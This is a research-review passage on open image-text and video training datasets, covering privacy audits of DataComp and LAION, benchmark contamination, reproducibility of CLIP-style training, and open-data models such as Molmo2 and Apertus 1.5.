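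CommonPool's makers ran a face detector over the images to protect the people in them, and their download tool blurs the detected faces by default. Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed at least 100 million images of real faces. Users can also turn the blurring off, and the published coordinates show where the detected faces are.

Much of this material was already public, and some people had clearly uploaded their own résumés, but posting a résumé to find work doesn't mean agreeing to its use in training a model. European data-protection law covers personal information even when it is public, while California's law exempts much public information. Getting the material taken down can also be difficult. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for the images to be removed, a LAION developer replied that the website hosting them was responsible.

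In Hong and colleagues' sample, 21.4 per cent of the links failed, about a fifth of them because the server refused permission. The captions and web addresses stay in the published table even when the owner has blocked access to the picture. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examines such refusals and other consent mechanisms across web-scraped image-text datasets. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026) covers pregnancy ultrasounds, which are especially sensitive.

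### What the data explain about models

Researchers called CLIP's success on ImageNet "zero-shot" recognition, meaning that the model handled a task it had not been trained for. Open data let them check how new such tasks really were. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, mostly objects such as "goldfish", appear in five open image-text datasets. An image-text pair counted only if a word search found the concept in the caption and a tagging model found it in the image.

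They compared these counts with the results of 34 models, 10 of them CLIP models and 24 image generators. For the CLIP models, performance on a concept followed roughly the same pattern across datasets and model sizes:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*f*)

Here *f* is the number of training pairs that contain the concept, and *a* and *b* depend on the model and the test. If *b* is 10 percentage points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a concept adds 10 points, and the next 10 points require another 90,000 examples. Over two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in all the datasets, so large improvements on most concepts would need far more data than is readily available on the web.

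To test whether the pattern arose because common concepts have more training images that resemble the test images, the team removed the 50 million most similar pairs from a set of 200 million and retrained. The pattern remained, and it also held for models trained on computer-generated images and captions. These checks don't rule out that rare things are often harder to recognise. A wormsnake, for example, looks a lot like other snakes, however many pictures of it a model has seen. With open data, researchers could test this more directly by changing how often a concept appears and retraining.

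The same search showed that the caption and picture had no concept in common in 5 per cent of pairs in LAION-400M and 36 per cent of pairs in YFCC-15M, a collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

Another audit, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), used open data to check whether benchmark scores can be trusted. It covers only text, so its figures don't apply directly to multimodal tests. It searched the training data of Ai2's Olmo 3 for reworded benchmark questions. For instance, one programming test asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain the same task with different wording and code. The team compared the questions numerically with 260 gigabytes of text, and an AI model then judged the closest matches. The audit found at least one such duplicate for every question in MBPP,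 a set of short programming problems, and for 76 per cent of those from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No standard method of removing test questions caught more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates.

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a reasoning test with no duplicates in the Olmo data they searched. They wrote four variants of each of 125 questions and mixed them into 10,000 training examples. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than the same models trained on clean data. Training on paraphrased questions can therefore make a model look better at a whole benchmark, including questions it has never seen in any form.

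Those 10 to 11 points don't measure how much Olmo 3's published scores are inflated. The team took the rate of four variants per 10,000 examples for each question from MBPP, but applied it to all 125 questions, so duplicates made up 5 per cent of the training set. Part of Olmo's gap also arose because the model trained on clean data got worse during the later rounds. Scores on a related test stayed flat, which suggests the gain was narrow, but Olmo scored close to chance on that test.

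### What a closed model's outputs can reveal

Researchers can look for traces of unpublished training data in several ways, all of which give partial answers. One is to make the model reproduce a training example. Hong and colleagues cite attacks that made ChatGPT output memorised personal information and others that recovered over a thousand training images from image generators. A close enough copy is strong evidence that the example was in the data. A failed attempt is very little evidence that it wasn't, because models don't memorise everything they are trained on and companies can block answers that would reveal training data.

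These attacks also work better when some of the data are public. In one, researchers gave Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen captions from the training set and got back images nearly identical to the training images. Without the captions, they would have had to guess which prompts to use. Another attack needed no captions but required further training of the model, which outsiders can't normally do with a closed model.

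Memorisation tests are even weaker for paraphrased benchmark questions because they usually check for matching strings. The researchers could search Olmo 3's training data directly. Qwen3 is an open-weight model with undisclosed training data, so they could add duplicates and measure the effect but could not count those already in the data.

A model's general behaviour is even more ambiguous evidence of what it was trained on. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts in their datasets, and 40 CLIP models did much worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Models trained on closed data from OpenAI and Google also did worse. This is consistent with those concepts being rare in the closed data too, but nobody outside the companies can count how often they appear. The Stanford report warned that a model can combine separate concepts into abuse imagery, so producing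 such imagery doesn't prove that the training data contained any.

Above all, a model's outputs don't reveal how common something is in its training data. Hong and colleagues could estimate the number of résumés in a dataset because they had a random sample of known size. Someone who extracts ten résumés from a closed model can't tell whether the training data contained ten or ten million.

### Unequal scrutiny of open and closed data

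Defenders of open data object that these audits punish the developers who allow them. LAION lost its main dataset for eight months, while companies that never published theirs faced no comparable search. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of about half of a logic benchmark in Olmo 3's data, a problem Ai2 then fixed. They warn that treating Olmo as unusually contaminated would create "a perverse incentive against transparency". Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that their audit could make developers more secretive.

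There is good evidence that some closed models share these faults. Hong and colleagues note that the makers of the closed image generators Midjourney and Imagen disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. OpenAI has said that it collected much of CLIP's data by crawling the internet itself, and Udandarao and colleagues found that the same concepts tend to be common or rare across web datasets collected in different ways. The evidence is weaker for closed datasets in general. Thiel's suspicion that other generative models have the problem "to varying degrees" is an expert's guess. A company with access to PhotoDNA could have screened out known abuse images before training, and outsiders can't tell which companies did.

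So known faults in an open dataset don't show that it is worse than a closed one that outsiders can't inspect. But this doesn't excuse the faults. Thiel argues that LAION could have removed all known abuse images during collection if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. 404 Media found that LAION's leaders had discussed the risk in public chats as early as 2021. LAION now recommends this kind of screening to everyone who builds datasets from the web.

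Publication also adds harm by giving more people access to personal information. If a company keeps a dataset with the same contents private, only that company has direct access, though its models may reveal some of the information. By the time of Hong and colleagues' audit, users had downloaded DataComp's datasets 2.2 million times, and each of them could obtain the same pictures and addresses.

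Schuhmann and colleagues argued that releasing LAION-5B openly would expose dangers that might otherwise go "unreported or unnoticed". The release did expose dangers, but only after the dataset had been public for well over a year. Access to the data wasn't enough to check for abuse images, which also required fingerprint databases and partners with legal permission to view the matches. Birhane and colleagues report that downloading just the English part of LAION-5B required 6.2 terabytes of storage. They want public bodies and funders to give independent auditors computing power, because they consider companies' audits of their own data less credible. Much of this checking could be done without publishing the data, since a child-protection body could run the same fingerprint checks inside a company.

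## Does open data make multimodal results reproducible?

Researchers have used public data to retrain CLIP, to try to reconstruct how OpenAI chose its training pairs, and to compare competing data filters under the same conditions. Their findings mostly agree. Exact reruns are much rarer, because links stop working and a step missing from the published method can change a score by several points even when all the data are available.

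### Running the same training twice

Two training runs on the same data with the same code still produce slightly different models, because training involves random choices. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained one small CLIP model twice on LAION-400M with identical settings. The two copies recognised 63.28 and 63.67 per cent of ImageNet pictures. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives a standard deviation of about 0.1 points for repeated runs of a model of that size. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a difference of two or three points between the scores of models trained on different datasets.

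Both groups were repeating their own runs and still had all their files. Outsiders have a harder time. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) compares a new filter with six earlier baselines on a DataComp pool that originally held 128 million image-text pairs. By June 2024, 22.3 per cent of the links no longer worked, so the researchers reran all six baselines on the remaining 99.6 million pairs. This made the comparison fair, but the new runs did not exactly repeat the original ones because they used only the surviving pairs.

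### Repeating CLIP's results on LAION's data

Replication, which needs only similar data, has been more successful. Cherti and colleagues used the open-source code OpenCLIP to train CLIP models of five sizes on up to 2.3 billion English image-text pairs from LAION. In a model name such as ViT-L/14, the letter indicates the image encoder's size and the number is the width in pixels of the patches it divides an image into. The retrieval score below is the share of captions for which the model ranked the correct image in its top five on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photos.

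| Encoder | Training data | Pairs seen, counting repeats | ImageNet | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million | 13 billion | 75.5 | 61.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2.3 billion | 34 billion | 75.2 | 71.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2.3 billion | 34 billion | 78.0 | 73.4 |

The near-tie on ImageNet makes LAION's data look better than it is, because the model trained on it ran for more than twice as long as OpenAI's. After 13 billion pairs, it scored only 73.1. Still, the main finding held up. A model can learn to recognise ImageNet's categories from web captions alone, and it doesn't need OpenAI's private collection to do so.

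Cherti and colleagues also asked how fast errors fall as training gets bigger. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to the computation spent on training it:

*E* = *β* × *C*^*α*

*E* is the error rate, *C* the computation and *β* a constant. The exponent *α* is negative, and the further it is below zero, the faster errors fall. For ImageNet, the team measured −0.11 with LAION's data and −0.16 with OpenAI's. Suppose that two models, one trained on each dataset, both get 30 per cent of pictures wrong, and that each developer then spends ten times as much computation:

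- LAION's data: 30 × 10^−0.11 = 30 × 0.776 ≈ 23.3 per cent
- OpenAI's data: 30 × 10^−0.16 = 30 × 0.692 ≈ 20.8 per cent

The order reverses on COCO retrieval, where the exponents are −0.08 for LAION and −0.05 for OpenAI. The same increase would cut a 30 per cent error to about 25.0 per cent for LAION and 26.7 per cent for OpenAI.

The team suspects that the selection methods explain the difference. OpenAI's search queries included every entry in WordNet, the dictionary-like database from which ImageNet takes its categories. LAION kept pairs whose text closely matched the picture, which is also what retrieval tests measure. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison includes only three published OpenAI encoders, and nobody outside the company could train more of them to add data points.

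One way to test a scaling law is to predict the performance of a model that nobody has trained yet. Cherti and colleagues predicted 79.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet for a larger encoder, ViT-g/14, after training on 34 billion image-text pairs. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) later listed such a model at 78.5 per cent.

In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025), Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues repeated the comparison with many more training runs, most of them short. They used 1.4 billion pairs from Re-LAION, the cleaned-up successor to the dataset that LAION had withdrawn. OpenAI's data again did better on classification and LAION's on retrieval, even though the training set had lost over a third of its pairs. This is good evidence that the pattern is real, but it isn't an independent check, because three of the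 researchers had also worked on the 2022 study.

Their formula is also more realistic. A pure power law implies that errors eventually shrink to almost nothing, so they added a minimum error that more training cannot reduce. For a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp's best dataset, the new formula predicted an accuracy of 79.6 per cent (range 78.8 to 80.4), compared with the 79.2 per cent that Gadre and colleagues had measured.

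### Reconstructing OpenAI's selection method

Xu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to reconstruct how OpenAI chose CLIP's training pairs. They objected to LAION's use of CLIP as a filter because the resulting dataset inherits whatever CLIP has learned, including its blind spots. OpenAI described using 500,000 search queries, with up to 20,000 pairs for each, and mentioned no such filter.

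That description exactly defines two groups of queries (all WordNet entries, and all words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia) but gives no cut-offs for two-word phrases or article titles. Xu and colleagues set the phrase cut-off to get about 100,000 phrases, then filled the remaining places with 61,235 titles. OpenAI had picked titles by search volume, but the team couldn't find that data, so they used page views from 26 random days. They also had to guess where the image-text pairs came from, and chose Common Crawl.

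They kept every English pair whose text contained at least one query, which left 1.6 billion. The matches were extremely lopsided. Some 114,000 queries matched nothing, while about 16,000 common ones, including "the" and "photo", produced roughly 95 per cent of all matches. The limit of 20,000 corrects for this. If a query has *n* matches, the chance that it selects any one of them is

*p* = min(1, 20,000 / *n*)

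The query "photo" had 54 million matches, so it selects about one in 2,700 of them. A pair stays if any of its queries selects it. So a pair whose caption names a rare orchid always stays if fewer than 20,000 captions mention that orchid, no matter how many common words the caption also contains.

Xu and colleagues trained three encoders on the remaining 400 million pairs, following OpenAI's training set-up, and compared the results with OpenAI's models and with models trained on LAION-400M. They also reran the tests on the older models, because different copies of a benchmark can give different scores.

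| Encoder | ImageNet: CLIP | ImageNet: LAION-400M | ImageNet: MetaCLIP | Average of 26 tests: CLIP | Average of 26 tests: MetaCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 56.6 | 58.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3 | 67.0 | 70.8 | 59.6 | 61.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.5 | 72.7 | 76.2 | 65.7 | 67.1 |

Much of the gain came from the limit on common queries. Without it, the smallest encoder scored 61.9 on ImageNet, even though it could draw on all 1.6 billion pairs.

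MetaCLIP clearly differs from CLIP. With the largest encoder, CLIP was far better at reading handwritten digits (76.4 against 61.7 per cent), while MetaCLIP was better at telling aircraft models apart (40.4 against 31.3 per cent). The experiment makes it likely that OpenAI's published selection method, applied to ordinary web pages, is enough to explain CLIP's performance, but it can't establish what was in OpenAI's dataset.

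MetaCLIP is only partly reproducible. Deitke and colleagues counted its data as open in their chart for Molmo, but Xu and colleagues announced the release of MetaCLIP's selection code and the number of pairs per query, so an outsider would have to rebuild the dataset from Common Crawl. The outsider would also need substitutes for two internal Meta systems that Xu and colleagues used, one to identify English text and one to remove harmful images.

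Even small differences in how data is collected can affect results. When Meta's team used its method to select a billion pairs from DataComp's public pool, the largest encoder scored 76.7 on ImageNet, compared with 79.0 for a billion pairs from Meta's pool. The team suspects the gap comes from DataComp's software, which collected only image addresses beginning with "http" and so missed the relative addresses that many well-made websites use.

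### DataComp: a contest between filters

Gadre and colleagues reversed the usual machine-learning contest, in which everyone gets the same training data and tries to build the best model. In the main track of their contest, DataComp, entrants only choose which image-text pairs to keep from a fixed pool, and the organisers' code trains and tests the models. A second track lets entrants bring data from elsewhere.

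The full pool has 12.8 billion pairs. The rules also fix the number of pairs a model sees in training, so stricter filtering doesn't mean less training. At the largest scale, someone who keeps 6.4 billion pairs trains on each twice, and someone who keeps 3.2 billion trains on each four times. Three smaller versions of the contest use random subsets of the pool. One run takes about four hours on a single graphics processor at the smallest scale and 81 hours on 512 of them at the largest.

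| Filter | Smallest scale: average of 38 tests | Largest scale: average of 38 tests | Largest scale: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 62.1 | 72.3 |
| LAION's rules | 13.3 | 63.6 | 75.5 |
| The 30% that CLIP scores highest | 17.3 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| The same 30%, but only images resembling ImageNet's | 14.4 | 66.3 | 79.2 |

The last filter produced DataComp-1B, which contains 1.4 billion image-text pairs. A ViT-L/14 trained on it beat OpenAI's ViT-L/14 by 3.7 points on ImageNet with the same amount of computation. Because every run used the same model and training code, the differences in the table must come from the data. Earlier comparisons between CLIP and models built to imitate it could not isolate the effect of the data in this way.

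The ImageNet figure needs some caution. Gadre and colleagues sorted the pool into 100,000 groups of similar images and kept the groups closest to ImageNet's training images, so their filter should do well on ImageNet. The filter also had the highest average score across all 38 tests, but LAION's rules did slightly better on retrieval.

The DataComp team also used their pool to check LAION's recipe. They filtered the pool with LAION's rules, took an equal number of pairs from LAION's dataset and trained a model on each set. The models scored 55.3 and 55.7 per cent on ImageNet. The same filter gave almost the same result on two separately collected pools, although Xu and colleagues' experience shows that this doesn't always happen.

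Almost any university can afford to run experiments at the smallest scale, but the results can mislead. Gadre and colleagues found that filters generally rank in a similar order at every scale. But a group that could afford only the smallest scale would have rejected the filter that performed best at the largest. That filter ranked fourth of seven at the smallest scale, perhaps because it leaves so few pairs there.

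### Newer comparisons on shared data

Nezhurina and colleagues address this problem by comparing whole scaling curves instead of single scores. They compared CLIP with MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions, on three public datasets. CLIP was better in small runs and MaMMUT in large ones, and the curves crossed at a similar amount of computation on all three datasets. Testing only below that point would have favored CLIP, even though it was the weaker design in large runs.

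Nezhurina and colleagues also tested a claim that outsiders couldn't check before. Google's SigLIP scores each image-text pair separately instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch, and Google reported that this worked better than CLIP. But Google had trained SigLIP on a private dataset, so the improvement could have come from the data. When Nezhurina's team trained both designs on DataComp-1B, SigLIP did no better than CLIP on ImageNet. The team didn't test whether SigLIP encoders work better inside a chat model.

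Among the datasets, models trained on DFN did best on both ImageNet and COCO retrieval. However, a filtering model trained on ImageNet and COCO chose DFN's image-text pairs, so these tests probably favored DFN over the other datasets. The team also tested DFN only in fairly small training runs.

Two projects from 2026 extend the approach to models that answer questions about images. *20/20 Vision Language Models* varies the pretraining data while holding the architecture, training recipe and computation constant. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* includes contests in which AI agents select instruction data for one of four existing models. Some of those models, such as Qwen2-VL, have undisclosed pretraining data, but this matters less for comparing methods than for a full rerun because every entrant starts from the same saved weights.

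### The InternVid discrepancy

Researchers can fail to reproduce a published score even when both the model and the tests are public. Hochlehnert and colleagues found this while validating LAION-BVD, which they wanted to compare with InternVid. InternVid's makers had published a checkpoint (a file of trained weights) for a ViCLIP video model, so Hochlehnert and colleagues didn't have to retrain it. When they ran the checkpoint, four of the five scores they could compare were lower than those InternVid's makers had reported.

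| Test | Reported | Checkpoint as published | Averaged with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400, recognising actions | 64.8 | 61.8 | 65.0 |
| MSR-VTT, finding the video for a text | 42.4 | 38.7 | 43.5 |
| MSR-VTT, finding the text for a video | 41.3 | 39.8 | 41.7 |
| MSVD, finding the video for a text | 49.1 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| MSVD, finding the text for a video | 75.1 | 74.1 | 74.5 |
| Overall average, including two more tests | – | 58.0 | 60.2 |

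The project's code repository held the explanation. InternVid's makers had started from a CLIP model and trained it further on video. Before testing it, they averaged every weight with the corresponding weight in the original CLIP:

final weight = 0.5 × CLIP weight + 0.5 × video-model weight

Each weight in the tested model was the average of its value in CLIP and its value after video training. Such averaging can restore some general ability that a model loses when it specialises. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged the weights in the same way, the overall average score rose from 58.0 to 60.2, and four of the five scores came within about a point of the reported ones. The fifth, for finding MSVD videos from a text, was already above the reported figure and rose further, so some smaller difference in the testing probably remains.

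Having InternVid's data would not have solved this. If the team had downloaded all ten million clips and repeated the training perfectly, they would have ended up with a model much like the published checkpoint and an average near 58.0. They might then have blamed missing videos or a wrong training setting, when the cause was a step after training that is recorded in a few lines in a repository and not in any dataset.

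### Dead links and withdrawn datasets

Several teams have measured how much of a link-only dataset they could still download. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) also reports this share for DataComp's smallest pool, which Hong and colleagues searched for personal documents.

| Dataset | Source | Date | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp, 128 million pairs | *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* | June 2024 | 22.3% |
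| DataComp, 12.8 million pairs | Hong and colleagues | April 2025 | 21.4% |
| DataComp, 12.8 million pairs | *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* | 2026 paper | 10.2% |
| Re-LAION, English research version | Nezhurina and colleagues | 2025 paper | about 30% |
| DFN-2B | Nezhurina and colleagues | 2025 paper | about 30% |

The DataComp rows show why these figures can't give a yearly rate of decay. The smaller pool is a random part of the larger one, so the two should decay at about the same speed. Instead, the losses barely changed between June 2024 and April 2025, and the 2026 paper reports only about half as much loss. Some teams may have downloaded their copies much earlier than they published. Servers also refuse some requests, so what a team retrieves can depend on its software and location. Each team trains on its own version of DataComp, and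 two papers can report results on nominally the same pool when their copies differ by more than a million pairs.

Many links are dead before a dataset is released. Gadre and colleagues tried to download about 40 billion images for DataComp and got 16.8 billion. LAION-BVD's builders lost about 40 per cent of the videos they tried to download, so anyone starting again from their public list of addresses would end up with a different collection.

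A legal demand can remove an entire dataset at once. WebVid-10M, which paired 10.7 million stock-footage clips with their web captions, was a common training set for video models until its makers withdrew it after such a demand. Only people who kept a copy can still repeat the experiments that used it. LAION-5B's withdrawal had a similar effect on the original OpenCLIP runs, because researchers can now get Re-LAION but not the exact dataset that Cherti and colleagues used.

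These problems have partial remedies. Gadre and colleagues published a fingerprint of every image in DataComp, so users can tell whether a link now leads to a different picture, but they can't use the fingerprints to recover missing images. Teams can rerun older methods on the images that remain, as the team behind the 2025 filter did, though this multiplies the computation needed for every comparison. They could also publish the list of pairs they managed to download, which would let others train on the pairs both teams have.

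Hosting the files solves the problem more completely. Wiedmann and colleagues did this with FineVision, partly because they thought research was harder to reproduce when public datasets were scattered across many sites. But hosting DataComp's files would have meant distributing billions of other people's pictures. Named, dated versions are a reasonable compromise. If a builder removes material and gives the result a new version number, later researchers can at least state exactly which data they used.

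### The cost of checking

Even with perfect data, few groups could repeat the largest experiments. Cherti and colleagues' 29 training runs used about 1.06 million GPU-hours and 370 megawatt-hours of electricity. Training one ViT-L/14 on LAION-400M until it had processed 13 billion pairs took 46,735 GPU-hours, equivalent to eight months on a server with eight of the same GPUs. Their ViT-H/14 would take more than three years on that server.

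Training now takes somewhat less computation. Nezhurina and colleagues trained a MaMMUT model similar in size to ViT-L/14 in about 35,300 processor-hours, and it reached 80.3 per cent on ImageNet. They also cut the computation needed to measure a scaling law by 98 per cent. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, on a schedule that fits the planned length of the run, so each length needs its own run. With a constant learning rate, researchers can instead test versions of the model saved at many points during one long run. MaMMUT still overtook CLIP at about the same point when measured this way.

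The team also published the saved models from its experiments. A group without a supercomputer can test those models and refit the curves, which would catch a mistake in the testing or the statistics. Somebody still has to pay to repeat the training to find out whether the stated data and code produce those models.

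## Can models trained on open data keep up with closed ones?

For CLIP-style encoders, open data had caught up with OpenAI's private collection by 2023, when DataComp's best dataset produced a stronger model. Closed models that answer questions about images and video are harder to match, because training such models requires costly instruction data and the closed ones improve every few months. In tests from around the end of 2025, the best models with open vision data scored about as well as open-weight models of similar size on many tasks. They also beat closed frontier models at pointing to objects in video and tracking them, but were well behind on long videos and on reasoning about images. Most of these open-data models contain a part, such as the backbone or the encoder, whose training data is undisclosed.

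### Molmo and its spoken captions

In 2024, the developers of the strongest open-weight models either withheld their training data or had a closed model write much of it. OpenAI's GPT-4V, for example, wrote the detailed captions in the ShareGPT4V dataset. Deitke and colleagues wanted to build Molmo without captions from a closed model, so they needed people to produce long ones. Asking annotators to type them worked poorly because people mentioned only a few prominent things, took a long time to write long paragraphs, and could paste in text from a commercial chatbot.

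Asking annotators to speak solved these problems. They answered seven questions about each image aloud, which produced more detail in less time, and each recording showed that no vision-language model had written the description. The captions were also far longer than COCO's, which average 11 words. Annotators also described things in images and clicked on every instance of them, producing 2.3 million pointing examples that trained Molmo to count by pointing.

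The largest model, Molmo-72B, beat Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and came second to GPT-4o in a human evaluation. Its backbone was Qwen2 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

### Molmo2's nine datasets

Ai2 extended the approach to video with Molmo2, which it released in December 2025. Clark and colleagues created nine datasets for it, five with human annotators and four mostly by machine.

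| Dataset | Contents | Source of the annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Captions for 104,000 videos | People speaking, with details added by models |
| AskModelAnything | 140,000 question-answer pairs on videos | People, refining a text model's answers |
| VideoPoint | Over 650,000 pointing queries on 280,000 videos | People clicking on video frames |
| VideoTrack | 29,704 tracking queries on 6,624 clips | People describing objects already tracked in older datasets |
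| MultiImageQA | 72,000 question-answer pairs on 45,000 sets of images | People, refining a text model's answers |
| CapQA | 1 million question-answer pairs on 200,000 videos | A text model reading machine-written captions |
| SubtitleQA | 300,000 question-answer pairs on 100,000 videos | A text model reading captions and transcripts |
| MultiImagePoint | Over 470,000 pointing and counting examples | Clicks from the first Molmo, regrouped by machine |
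| SynMultiImageQA | 188,000 examples with charts, tables and documents | Computer-generated images and questions |

For the captions, the team started with more than 10 million short videos and removed those in which little happens. They compressed each video and calculated

informativeness = compressed size in bits / (duration × width × height)

Videos that compress to almost nothing, such as a motionless slide, got low scores. The team dropped videos scoring more than one standard deviation below the mean, then picked about 1 per cent of the rest for variety. Annotators watched four or five short clips per video with the sound off, described each one aloud, corrected the automatic transcript and then described the whole video. A text model tidied the result and merged it with captions that the first Molmo wrote for single frames. The merged captions average 924 words, compared with 547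 in LLaVA-Video-178K, an open dataset captioned by a closed model.

The machine-written frame captions turned out to be essential. Clark and colleagues scored a model's captions by precision (*P*), the share of its statements that also appear in human captions, and recall (*R*), the share of the human statements that it includes. The two combine into one score:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A model trained on captions from the human transcripts alone had a precision of 66.7 and a recall of 13.3, for an F1 of about 22. Adding the frame captions lowered precision to 59.5 but nearly doubled recall to 25.4, and F1 rose to about 36. The people described what happened, and Molmo's frame captions added small visual details they had left out.

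### Pointing and tracking

When asked how many times a robot grasps a block, Molmo2 outputs a list of points as plain text. Each point has a time, a position in the frame and a number identifying the object or event, so the last number is also the count. In a 4-billion-parameter version trained for this task, pointing before counting raised accuracy on Ai2's counting test from 28.1 to 34.5 per cent.

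On Ai2's test of video pointing, Molmo2-8B had an F1 of 38.4, compared with 20.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 4.1 for GPT-5 and 1.5 for the open-weight Qwen3-VL-8B. The lead is large, but the test has only 181 examples, and Ai2 made it with much the same procedure as Molmo2's training data. The other models were not trained on data made this way, although Ai2 tried several prompts for them and accepted boxes instead of points.

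Varying the training data gives a better idea of where the skill comes from. A small model trained for video pointing only on existing academic datasets scored 9.0 on the pointing test, and one trained only on VideoPoint scored 35.0. Training on the new data clearly improved what this test measures. But on a counting test derived from BURST, an older tracking dataset, the model trained on academic data did slightly better, at 61.6 per cent against 60.0. The full Molmo2-8B scored 60.8 per cent on that test and Gemini 3 Pro 44.0, though Molmo2's training mixture includes several hundred examples from BURST.

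Tracking means following an object through a video. The usual score, J&F, averages how well the predicted region overlaps the true one and how well their outlines match. On Ai2's own tracking test, Molmo2-8B scored 56.2, while the best closed model, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 47.9. The paper lists Gemini 3 Pro's score as 41.1 in the abstract but 44.6 in the detailed results.

J&F can overstate performance in crowded scenes, where one large region covering several dancers can score well. For example, the first Molmo, combined with the segmentation tool SAM 2, scored 54.2 on J&F but had an F1 of only 14.0 for placing points on the right objects. Molmo2-8B had an F1 of 57.1, compared with 32.2 for Gemini 3 Pro, a larger lead than on the less strict J&F.

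Tests made by other groups are stronger evidence. Molmo2-8B beat Gemini 3 Pro by between 6 and 20 points on all four that Clark and colleagues used, but Molmo2's training data included examples from the source datasets of three of them. The fourth, ReasonVOS, is probably the fairest comparison, and Molmo2-8B won it by 65.8 to 52.6. Clark and colleagues' own results show versions of Sa2VA, a specialised segmentation model, slightly ahead of Molmo2 on two tracking benchmarks, although they write that Molmo2 outperforms every baseline on all of them.

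These leads date from the end of 2025, before Google released Gemini 4 in the autumn of 2026. Molmo2 supports pointing and tracking mainly in videos of up to three minutes, and it sometimes repeats the same point in every frame. No model in the comparison scored above 40 per cent on Ai2's own video counting and pointing tests.

### Long videos and reasoning

Molmo2 does less well on broader tests. The table below shows results from Clark and colleagues for two Molmo2 models, two open-weight models of similar size and two closed ones. MMMU consists of university-level questions that involve images. The last column is based on more than 105,000 human comparisons of pairs of answers, mostly to open-ended questions about videos.

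| Model | Short videos | Long videos | Single images | MMMU | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-O-7B | 68.1 | 59.2 | 79.7 | 45.8 | 1033 |
| Molmo2-8B | 69.9 | 64.1 | 81.7 | 53.0 | 1057 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.3 | 63.5 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 1054 |
| Eagle2.5-8B | 67.0 | 65.2 | 81.2 | 55.8 | 1019 |
| GPT-5 | 73.1 | 76.3 | 83.7 | 81.8 | 1031 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.0 | 78.8 | 86.2 | 85.2 | 1082 |

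Molmo2-8B is close to Gemini 3 Pro on short videos but almost 15 points behind on long ones. It scores 32 points below Gemini on MMMU, one of 11 single-image tests, but makes up for this in the average because it is strong at counting and at everyday questions about photographs. Its training data also includes the training questions that accompany several of these tests. Deitke and colleagues had warned that this can affect scores considerably, and outsiders can't check how far closed developers do the same. On questions about several images at once, Molmo2-8B averaged 56.4 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 81.9.

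The human preference scores look much more even. They use the Elo scale from chess, on which the chance that people prefer model A to model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

where *A* and *B* are the two models' scores. Gemini 3 Pro leads Molmo2-8B by 25 points, so people should prefer its answer about 54 per cent of the time. However, preference isn't the same as accuracy. GPT-5 has a lower preference score than its cheaper version, GPT-5 mini, which it beats on both the short-video and long-video averages. Molmo2's annotators explained that they liked its habit of giving details when needed and short answers otherwise. They liked its video captions less, partly because the longest ones sometimes ended in repeated or nonsensical text.

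### Apertus 1.5

Most Molmo2 models add vision to another developer's text model. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS instead started from their own model, Apertus 1.0, which they had trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of openly documented text. For Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, they continued the training with images and sound, using about 4 trillion more tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion for the 70-billion one. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the process.

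Apertus 1.5 uses the image tokenizer of an earlier model, Emu3.5, instead of the usual kind of vision encoder. The tokenizer replaces each square of 16 × 16 pixels with one of 131,072 codes. A 512 × 512 pixel image becomes a 32 × 32 grid of codes, or 1,024 tokens, which the model processes much as it processes words. Because the model can also learn to predict the next code, the first stage of training could use images without captions. Later stages paired images with text.

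The smaller model was trained on 821.6 million vision samples in total. The team used only openly available datasets, excluded those with restrictive licences and removed pages whose owners had opted out of crawling, including pages from older crawls. Where captions were missing or repetitive, they used open-weight models to write new ones. They kept text at roughly 60 per cent of the smaller model's continued training because adding images can damage a model's language skills.

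The smaller Apertus 1.5 model outperforms other fully open models of similar size on tests of knowledge, cultural understanding and following instructions. It also beats all the open-weight models in the comparison at following instructions. Xu, Turki and colleagues describe its image results as competitive with those of other fully open multimodal models, and strongest on documents, but specialised vision models are still better at perception.

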